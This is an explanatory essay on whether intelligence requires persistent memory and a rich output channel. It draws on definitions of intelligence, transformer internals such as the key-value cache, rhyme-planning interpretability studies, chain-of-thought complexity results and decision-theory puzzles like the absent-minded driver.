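# Does intelligence require persistent memory and a rich output channel?

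## What the question means

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. By itself, a model keeps nothing between conversations and can only produce text, yet the best models now solve mathematics problems at the level of an olympiad gold medal. Some researchers conclude that machines are already intelligent, while others hold that a system that retains so little, or has so few ways to act, cannot be intelligent.

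A language model produces text one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. Software splits the text so far into tokens and runs the model's network on them. Each run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", for example, the token "Paris" might get 0.95 while thousands of others share the remainder. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a marker that ends the reply. A key-value cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the software doesn't have to recompute them. The network's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same throughout. A chatbot can refer to something the user wrote ten minutes earlier because the software feeds the whole conversation back in as part of the text.

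Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued for machine intelligence in a 2026 Comment in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they hold that current language models already are artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean real competence across many fields. They try to separate what intelligence requires from what humans merely happen to have through evolution. They put motor abilities in the second group, since the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

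Several critics attack the evidence. Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that a system can do well on benchmarks, the standardized tests for AI systems, without having general intelligence. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a preprint, makes the same argument but grants that models have solved some open problems in mathematics. Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text is enough to explain what they do, without inferring intelligence. But the well-known part of that mechanism is the loop of drawing and appending tokens. It is much less clear why the weights favour a correct proof over a plausible wrong one, and Bergen writes that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". If a full mechanical explanation ruled out intelligence, a finished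 neuroscience would also rule it out in people. The computer scientist Yann LeCun criticizes the systems themselves, and lists persistent memory among the abilities that language models lack.

### Working definitions of intelligence

How much memory matters depends on what one means by intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed ten definitions by psychologists and others into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation *o* and a reward *r*, the agent responds with an action *a*, and a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂… builds up. The agent is a rule π that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the whole history, written π(a₃ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂…) for action a₃ in the third round. Its score in one environment is its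 expected total reward. The history is an input to the rule, and Legg and Hutter leave open how the agent gets from history to action. Both a program that receives a full transcript at every step and an animal that stores its past in its brain therefore qualify as agents.

Whether remembering past events is useful depends on the environment. In the Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which requires no memory. If each coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, two heads come up 81 percent of the time and one head only 18 percent, so the best guess is two. But a player who doesn't know about the bias at first can discover it only by keeping track of the tosses.

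François Chollet gives learning a larger role. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account how much the test situations differ from the practice ones. He considers skill alone weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. In his formal model, an intelligent system has an internal state and a rule that updates the state after each situation, response and piece of feedback. The system uses that state to generate a "skill program", a frozen snapshot of what it can do at the task, and the evaluation tests this program.

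Chollet's definition requires some retention, because a system that carried nothing from one practice round to the next could not improve with practice. For simplicity, his model returns the system to a blank state at the start of each new task, though he adds that it could be extended to lifelong learning. The snapshot often needs no memory of its own. In chess, for example, the board shows the whole position, and a program can choose a good move without knowing how the pieces got there.

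Other definitions centre on flexible reasoning. A statement by 52 experts, which Legg and Hutter reproduce, lists the abilities to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas, and "learn quickly and learn from experience". Reasoning through a problem requires some way of holding the intermediate steps. Whether intelligence also requires longer-lasting memory depends on whether every item on the list is necessary. A system that cannot learn from experience fails the definition if they all are, but only lacks one of the listed abilities if the items form a loose cluster. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) weights ten abilities equally, so storing new long-term memories counts for a tenth of the total score.

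Nobody has shown that any of these definitions is correct. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that existing systems may trivially meet definitions based on performance, and that Chollet's definition may be so narrow that its tests measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### Three senses of "requires"

The word "requires" is as ambiguous as "intelligence". A **constitutive requirement** for intelligence would be something without which nothing could count as intelligent, just as nobody can count as a widow without having been married.

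A **practical requirement** is something an agent needs to succeed at certain tasks. Painting a ceiling requires a ladder in this weaker sense. A painter without a ladder is still a painter, and could use scaffolding or a long-handled roller instead.

An **evidential requirement** is something observers need in order to tell whether an agent is intelligent. Similarly, a driving examiner must see candidates drive to judge their skill, though someone who misses the test may still be an excellent driver.

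People arguing about language models often shift from one of these senses to another. Suppose someone reasons that a system without persistent memory could not run a business for a year, and so is not intelligent. This moves from a practical requirement to a constitutive one. The inference works only if running a business for a year, or something like it, is part of what intelligence is, and many people whom everyone calls intelligent could not do it. One clear case of an intelligent being without lasting memory would refute the constitutive claim but not the practical one.

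Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), a reply to Chen and his colleagues, draws a similar distinction. It holds that anyone who credits AI with intelligence must first answer a metaphysical question, roughly what intelligence is, and an epistemological one, roughly how one could establish that a machine has it. Legg and Hutter come close to the distinction when they explain why their agents must act. They write that an agent with no goal, or with no desire to affect its surroundings, could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. They chose to set that kind of intelligence aside and require action for these evidential and practical reasons, so their definition cannot prove that a being unable to act has no intelligence.

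The evidential sense also applies to memory. Most standard intelligence tests are static, in Legg and Hutter's term, meaning that they pose one-off problems and do not directly measure learning. In a dynamic test, the examiner gives feedback after each attempt and looks for improvement in the next. A system with no persistent memory can do well on a static test, and also on a dynamic one if it has access to the record of the whole session. An observer cannot learn from either score what the system would retain a week later.

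### Kinds of memory

Working memory is information that someone holds and uses during a single task, such as the carried digit in mental addition. Psychologists sort longer-lasting memory by its content. *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* distinguishes episodic memory, which is memory of events in one's own life, from semantic memory, which covers facts and meanings, such as the capitals of countries. Procedural memory is knowing how to do something, and *Memory and Self* gives riding a bike, driving a car and playing the piano as examples. People often have one kind without another, as most adults know the capital of France but don't remember learning it.

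The dispute is about persistent memory, which is information that an agent acquires and can still use after the task or conversation has ended. This information can be an event, a fact or a skill.

A language model's weights don't fit neatly into any one type of memory on the psychologists' list. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) classes them as implicit procedural memory. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) also treats a model's core mechanism as procedural, and adds that models lack episodic memory. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) instead compares the weights to abstract long-term memory. Each comparison is partly right, because a model uses the same weights to name a capital city, which a person does from semantic memory, and to form a grammatical sentence, which a person does from long practice. The human terms may be the wrong way to classify storage.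 *Learning to Remember* (2026) uses them only as a vocabulary and sorts systems by where the information is stored.

When a model learned something matters more here than what we call that knowledge. The weights store an enormous amount of information that persists across conversations, but all of it comes from training, and an ordinary conversation adds nothing to it. Someone who complains that a model "has no memory" can therefore only mean that it retains nothing new.

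The context is all the text the model can take into account when it produces the next token. It is the nearest thing the model has to working memory, and *AI Meets Brain* classes it that way. Sumers and colleagues use "working memory" more broadly, for a store that the surrounding software keeps between calls to the model and uses to compose each new input. They describe the models themselves as stateless, meaning they keep no information from one call to the next.

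Saved notes are files or databases that the software keeps after a conversation ends. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* gives the example of Reflexion, a system in which a language model reflects on its failed attempts at a task. The software stores the conclusions ("there is no dishwasher in kitchen") and adds them to the context on later attempts. A note is persistent memory while it is in the file and working memory once the model reads it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the software must paste whatever it retrieves into the prompt before the model can use it.

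Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Always-On Agents* that developers still usually build agents to reset after each task. They call these agents "episodic" because each task is a closed episode, which is confusing because an agent with episodic *memory* is nearly the opposite. Their "always-on" agents retain information across sessions and can adapt over time without changes to their weights. For example, a coding assistant might remember a project's conventions for weeks.

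Whether an agent such as Reflexion has learned or merely has better notes depends on whether the notes count as part of the agent. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the model itself. Sumers and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning system called XTX that periodically fine-tunes a small language model on its own high-scoring runs. Afterwards the model's weights are different, so it can respond differently to the same prompt. Deleting Reflexion's notes, by contrast, brings back the old behaviour. One can argue that the notes belong to the agent as much as the weights do. Both ways of drawing the boundary are coherent, and the model alone can retain nothing while the model and its files together retain a good deal.

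### What an output channel is

An output channel is the set of signals an agent can use to affect or inform the world. Channels differ in kind (speech, gesture, typed text, limb movement), in capacity in bits per second, and in the number of exchanges, which is how many times the agent can act again after seeing a response.

The kind of output channel matters because some tasks require a particular one. The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, which it can't do with text alone. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with objects. AGI came to mean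 the ability to do cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. Text can also produce other kinds of action when it controls software or machines. In the agents that Sumers and colleagues describe, software executes the model's output as a command, which may call a function or move a robot. The model still emits tokens, but the agent as a whole has a wider output channel than the model.

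The capacity of an output channel can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. An agent that can only signal left, right, up or down sends at most two bits per action. A person who can answer only yes or no, once every two seconds, sends at most half a bit per second. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens and produces 50 of them a second (round figures, for illustration) can send at most 16.6 bits per token, or about 830 bits per second. Real text falls well below this limit because much of it is predictable. The number of bits also doesn't measure a message's consequences, which can be large even for a single bit, such as a verdict of guilty or not guilty.

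Taking turns matters separately from channel capacity. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possibilities, but the questioner can choose each question in light of the last reply only if the answers come one at a time. The agent benefits from taking turns too. A player in the biased version of the Two Coins Game who had to submit every guess beforehand could not use what the tosses revealed, however good their memory.

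Chollet distinguishes a system's input, the situations it can receive, from its output, the responses it can give. One can be much richer than the other. A language model can take in a long document and then emit one token. Hawking could produce only a few words a minute in his later years, but he could see, hear and read. His case therefore counts against the view that intelligence needs a rich output channel, but it doesn't address the separate objection that a language model has never seen or handled the things it writes about.

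## What a language model carries from one token to the next

While a language model processes its latest token, it can use results it computed at earlier tokens, and those results contain far more than the words do. People often say instead that a model "wakes up" at every token, reads the text, produces one more token and forgets everything. A system like that could hardly pursue a thought, because it would have only the words to go on. This description is misleading about forgetting, but it is right about where the information comes from, since the text and the weights together fix the probabilities for the next token.

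### Inside a forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The textbook chapter *Transformers* puts the number of layers at 12 to 96, or more. Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. Each token has its own vector throughout the stack, and every layer adds something to it.

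A layer works in two steps. The first, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the vector by fixed matrices of weights. It then compares the query *q* at position *p* with the key *k* at every position *j* up to *p*, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values *v*:

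weight(p, j) = softmax over j of (qₚ · kⱼ / √d)

output(p) = the sum over j of weight(p, j) × vⱼ

Here *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the query at "it" might match the key at "trophy" closely, so most of the average would come from the value at "trophy". Each layer has several units, called heads, that do this in parallel with different matrices. In the second step, a small network processes the vector at each position separately.

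These layers can work out facts that never appear in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, their employer. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognizable concepts. When they gave the model "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they found features for Texas linking Dallas to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model was using Texas as an intermediate step, although the prompt didn't mention it.

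After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities, and the software draws a token from them. The draw discards much of the information in those probabilities. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95, or it might give "Paris" 0.4 and "Lyon" 0.35, but if the software draws "Paris", the text is the same in both cases. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama-3.1-70B, each token carries at most 17 bits.

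### The key-value cache

If the text were the only thing that passed from one token to the next, 17 bits would be the limit. But attention at a new position also needs the keys and values from all the earlier positions, and these are what the key-value cache holds. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, give the number of stored values per token as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size,

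where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, which makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers for each token. At 16 bits per number, that is about 2.6 million bits, or some 150,000 times as much as the token itself can carry.

At a later position, a layer can use these numbers only if they came from a lower layer. Layer 41 at the newest token can use the results of the first 40 layers at every earlier token, but layer 10 can use only those of the first 9. No layer at a later position can use the last layer's output directly, because no layer is above it. That output affects later tokens only through the token that the software draws from it. Information from a higher layer can therefore reach a lower layer only as a token.

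The cache adds no information to the text and the weights. The vectors that enter the first layer depend only on the tokens and their positions. Fixed matrices turn these vectors into the first layer's keys and values, which determine the vectors that enter the second layer, and so on up to the top layer. Chance comes in only when the software draws a token, which then becomes part of the text. The cache can therefore be deleted and recomputed, just as the calculated cells in a spreadsheet can be recovered from its entries and formulas.

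Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always choosing the most probable token, and the two outputs were identical every time. These models are small, but the argument doesn't depend on size. In practice, hardware can introduce small rounding differences by adding the same numbers in a different order.

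A language model wakes up afresh at each token in the sense that it has no private store of information beyond the text. But if it recomputed everything from that text, it would produce the same intermediate results at the same positions as before, and the newest position would use them just as if the software had kept them. If the model had computed "Texas" at an early token, it would compute it there again. A person with amnesia who finds a page in their own handwriting is in a different position, because they can reread the words but have to guess what they were thinking.

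The cache also matters in practice because some software discards parts of it to save memory and doesn't recompute them. Qasim and colleagues compared five methods of doing this and found that only 5 to 28 percent of the tokens matched those the same model produced with a full cache. *KV Cache as a Reasoning Primitive for Long Context Reasoning* describes this as a working memory problem, in which a model contradicts itself in a long text when the software has discarded premises it needs. The network can no longer access those premises, even though they may still be on the user's screen.

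### Preparing words in advance

Rhyming poetry is a convenient test of whether a model uses its earlier results to prepare what it will write later. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model had therefore begun preparing the rhyme in advance, rather than looking for one only when it got to the last word.

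The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", trying this at one token after another. Only the intervention at the line break affected the final word. The features also influenced the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that led to "habit". When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

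A line break is the same token in every poem, so any difference between the line break before a line ending in "rabbit" and the one before a line ending in "night" must be in the vectors that the network computes there. Later words can use that difference only through the keys and values cached at that position. The model works out this information early and uses it several words later, without writing it down in between. If the software deleted the cache and recomputed it, the plan for how the line ends would come back too, because it follows from the first line of the poem.

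Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed some plans or the model doesn't always plan. They also say that the examples they present are cases where their tracing method worked, and estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So the study shows that a model can prepare a word in this way, but not how often it does.

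Later studies tested open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a strict standard for what counts as a plan. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Suppose a model has a representation of "Austin" when it reaches "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". If that representation causes it to write "Austin", this is forward planning. There is no backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

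Hanna and Ameisen began with a task in which a model has to prepare for only one word. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose "an" rather than "a" because "accountant" comes next. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. When they switched off the features for the coming noun, the models did worse on "an". Multiplying those features by five in cases that a model had got wrong improved its results considerably, but boosting random features didn't help.

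Couplets gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, not far below the roughly 60 percent of lines that the largest model rhymes correctly without interference. But the words the models then wrote in the middle of the second line made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words had. These models mostly seemed to start the second line with little preparation and to draw on the end of the first line as the rhyme came near.

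Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive view after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's vectors at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, did the same for another sound, and took the difference. They then added it to the vector at a single token of a new poem. One first line ended in "a bird's wing", and the model's usual second line was "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed the model towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the middle of the line prepared for the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to fill in the last word again. Every model produced the intended rhyme sound more often than chance.

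Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle words of a line lean towards its rhyme at all. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the middle words of an altered line lean towards the new rhyme more than those of the original line did. The first test could therefore detect a slight lean that the second would miss.

The last word of the first line is the only place where interventions worked in all 23 models, but an effect there could occur without any plan. If you change the network's representation of "wing" so that it resembles "night", a model that just looks back at that word before rhyming will also produce a different rhyme. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning, because the line break has no sound of its own to rhyme with. In Maar and colleagues' tests, the line-break effect was pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two models from Google.

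Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, got a similar result with another method. They first trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from the network's vectors. At the line break, this worked well in Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the largest models of three families. They then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other poem's rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples. The swap had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which didn't use the rhyme information at the line break and kept relying on the last word of the first line.

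*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for the effect in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin injected a rhyming word's feature at the line break, the model usually wrote that word first on the new line, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. Replacing everything the network had computed at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the network alone. Because his models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jacopin treats these results as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not as a refutation.

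The studies show that some models prepare a rhyme before they start the line, and that many others do little more than look back at the earlier rhyming word when they need the rhyme. Size seems to help, although Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the open models studied, showed no effect at the line break. All of these models are well behind the leading systems of 2026. But even a model that only looks back doesn't start afresh at each token, because it uses the vectors it computed when it first processed the rhyming word, which include how the word sounds.

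### What a single pass can compute

In each forward pass, a vector goes through a fixed number of layers. Results can move only from lower layers to higher ones, so the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before can be no longer than the stack of layers. For Llama-3.1-70B, that limit is 80 layers, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer text only lets the network do more computation in parallel.

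Suppose someone lines up five cups, labelled A to E, and gives a list of swaps, such as first and third, then second and fifth. The task is to give the final order. A person would usually follow the swaps one at a time, which takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. Working in parallel takes fewer steps. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the five positions, so combining all the neighbouring pairs at once leaves 500 rearrangements, then 250, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, while the model's number of layers stays the same.

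William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve in one pass only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve when each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than another class called NC¹. If they are right, tracking swaps among five or more objects is outside TC⁰. With four or fewer objects, a shortcut of fixed depth exists.

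Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, traces the limit to how developers train these networks. To train on enormous amounts of text, they need a network that can process all the positions at the same time, so the computation at each position can't depend on the full result of the one before.

This theorem only describes what happens when the list of swaps keeps getting longer and the network stays the same. If each round of pairing took four layers, an 80-layer network would have room for 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps. So if such a model gets a list of 50 swaps wrong, the likely reason is that training never led it to the shortcut, not that it has too few layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer can solve problems of this kind if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.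 Other tasks have no known shortcut. When a computer runs a program, for example, each instruction may depend on the result of the last, so a network that tried to work out the final result in one pass would run out of layers if the program were long enough.

### Written steps as working memory

A chain of thought gets around the limit. After the first swap, the model writes the new order of the cups, say "CBADE". It then applies the second swap to "CBADE" and writes down the result, and so on to the end of the list. Each pass now has little to compute. Writing a token feeds a result from the last layer back into the first, so all 80 layers can work on it again.

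Carrying the order of five cups from one token to the next doesn't require a wide channel. There are 120 possible orders, so specifying one takes less than 7 bits, and a single 17-bit token could in principle hold it. The cache at the same position holds 163,840 numbers but can't do the same job, because none of them can return to the first layer. In this example the model benefits from another pass through its layers, and how much information it carries into that pass hardly matters.

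In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much the written steps add to what a transformer can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can keep track of any fixed number of objects as they are swapped. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results assume a slightly generalized transformer, and they concern what it could do with suitable weights, not whether training will find those weights.

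Garrison shows that text can in theory serve as working memory even though a model can only add to it, whereas a computer can overwrite its memory. His proof imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. To change a symbol, the system adds a note with the symbol's place on the tape, its new value and the step number. To read that place later, it finds the most recent note about it. A model that follows the cups does something similar when it uses the latest order and ignores the old ones. Garrison acknowledges that his theorem restates classic results. Real models also fall short of his ideal system, since their contexts are finite and a wrong order at the fortieth swap would spoil all the later ones.

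Written text is therefore working memory in a fairly literal sense. The model writes down a result and uses it later in the same task, much as a person does long division on paper. Most people can divide small numbers without paper, and a model can work out without written steps that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. For longer chains of steps, the model needs somewhere to store intermediate results. The cache makes a result available only to layers above the one that produced it, while a written result is available to every layer.

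But the text isn't a full record of how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel routes, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, its answer described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Steps written before an answer are different from an explanation given afterwards, and in the cups example the model does depend on what it wrote. Still, a written step can hold a useful result without describing the computation behind it.

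### Dots and vectors in place of words

Extra tokens could help a model because of their content, or only because they give the network more positions at which to compute. To tell these apart, researchers have models produce or read meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before the answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on two artificial problems, one of which was to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With dots, the transformers solved problems that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately, but they learned to use the dots only with a special kind of training.

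More recent models seem able to use filler tokens without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave mathematics problems to models that had to answer without writing any steps. Claude Opus 4.5 got about 45 percent right, and about 51 percent when he added filler or repeated the problem. This modest gain can't have come from written reasoning.

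Dots help with some problems and not others because a dot is always the same token, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. The network can use the dots' positions to check many combinations of three numbers in parallel, which helps it find three that sum to zero. But the dots add no sequential steps, so they don't help with a task that needs a longer chain of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal made this precise in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) by showing that filler lets a transformer of fixed depth solve every problem in TC⁰ but none outside it.

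In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues fed the vector from the last layer directly back in as the next input instead of using it to choose a token. The result therefore returned to the first layer without being reduced to a few bits. They tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On logic problems that require a search through many possible steps, the version that passed vectors got 97 percent right, compared with about 78 percent for the version that wrote out its steps. On school mathematics, it got about 34 percent, compared with 43 percent with written steps.

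A vector may help with searching because it can represent several possible next steps at once, while a token commits the model to one. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Hanlin Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can use vectors to decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. The number of steps it needs is at most the number of links in the longest of the shortest routes between points. The best known method for written tokens and a fixed number of layers needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points.

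A model that reasons in vectors still has no information beyond the text and the weights, because it computes the first vector from the text and each later one from the vector before it. But the software could no longer recompute the cache by processing all the positions together. It would have to repeat the vector steps one after another, because the text doesn't record their results.

Language may have advantages, though. Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that words make general reasoning feasible because they leave out most of the detail. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* about 3. He points out that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language, and in a 2026 note he adds that models trained to write out long chains of thought support his view. His main evidence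 concerns training, however, and a model could learn from text but later reason in vectors. The experiments with GPT-2 are too small to tell whether it would lose anything by doing so.

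## What agents without memory can do

An agent with a memoryless policy chooses each action only from what it observes at that moment. It takes action *a* with probability π(a | o), where *o* is the current observation. A simple thermostat follows such a policy, turning the heating on whenever the room is below 20 degrees and off whenever it isn't. By contrast, a language model can consult the whole conversation every time it produces a token, and Legg and Hutter's agents could use their entire history.

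### A corridor and two rooms

A corridor has a sign at the entrance and a junction at the far end. The sign reads "left" or "right", each half the time, and the reward is in the branch it names. The junction always looks the same, so a memoryless agent that reaches it must turn left with some fixed probability *q*, whatever the sign said. Left is correct half the time, so the agent's chance of success is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for any *q*. An agent with one bit of memory can store "left" or "right" and succeed every time.

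The agent can do just as well without any memory if it has a piece of chalk. At the sign, it starts a line along the left or right edge of the floor, and at each later step it sees the end of the line and extends it. At the junction, it turns towards the side with the line. Every action still depends only on what the agent sees at the time, because the missing bit is on the floor, whether or not one counts the floor as part of the agent's memory.

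If the current observation shows everything relevant, as the grid does in tic-tac-toe, some memoryless policy is as good as any policy that uses the past. A memoryless agent can do worse when two situations look alike but call for different actions. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out how much reward it can lose this way. Their simplest example amounts to two identical-looking rooms with the same two buttons, but a different button wins in each room. Pressing the winning button earns a prize and sends the agent to the other room. Pressing the other button brings a penalty of the same size and leaves the agent where it is.

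Suppose the prize is 10 points and the agent presses 100 times. An agent that could tell the rooms apart would win every time and finish with 1,000 points. A memoryless agent that always presses the same button wins at most once, then gets stuck in the room where that button loses, and finishes with −980 at best. A memoryless agent that tosses a coin before each press finishes with zero on average. An agent that alternates between the buttons loses at most its first press and finishes with at least 980, but it has to remember which button it pressed last.

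Confusing just two situations can lower an agent's score by an unlimited amount, because the prize can be as large as one likes. A larger prize also raises every score in proportion, so the size of the loss matters less than the fact that a small gap in what an agent can see may ruin its results. Singh and colleagues call it unfounded to hope that standard learning methods will degrade gracefully. They also show that a memoryless agent may have no policy that is best from every starting point. In the corridor, turning left more often helps when the sign reads "left" and hurts just as much when it reads "right". Michael Littman showed in the same year that even finding the best fixed memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

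These results concern worst cases. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many settings where the agent sees only part of the situation. But an agent that has to guess is unlikely to succeed when many choices must all be right. If the corridor had ten identical junctions and the sign gave a direction for each, a memoryless agent guessing at every junction would get through about once in 1,024 attempts.

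### The absent-minded driver

Tossing a coin helps the agent with the buttons, which faces the same-looking choice repeatedly in one run, but not the agent in the corridor, which faces it only once. The mathematician John Isbell proved in 1957 that if an agent never faces the same-looking choice twice in a run, some policy without chance does at least as well as any policy that uses it.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) illustrates this with a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

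If he plans to take any exit he sees, he leaves at the first and gets 0. If he plans to keep driving, he gets 1. Suppose that at each exit he instead continues with probability *p*, perhaps by rolling a die. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, which has probability p(1 − p), and he ends up at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is therefore

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

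If the driver tosses a coin at each exit to decide whether to continue (p = ½), his expected payoff is 1.25. The best probability of continuing is 2/3, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3, although he then gets home only two times in nine. A driver who remembers whether he has passed an exit gets a payoff of 4 every time.

Forgetting thus loses this driver two-thirds of the payoff he could have had. That is a severe practical handicap, but it would be odd to call him unintelligent. He works out the best policy for someone who will forget, which takes more thought than driving home with a normal memory. He does keep most of his memory, though, since he still knows the road, the payoffs and his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also assume that he has no external aids. If he could fold in a wing mirror at the first exit as a reminder that he had passed it, he would get the full 4.

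They themselves were interested in what the driver should think once he is on the road. Suppose he has decided always to continue. Any exit he comes to is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he expects from his plan. He now wants to change the plan, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences are the same. Randomizing doesn't remove the problem. With *p* = 2/3, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he should be 60 percent confident that any exit he comes to is the first. If he uses that probability to recalculate the best value of *p*, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3.

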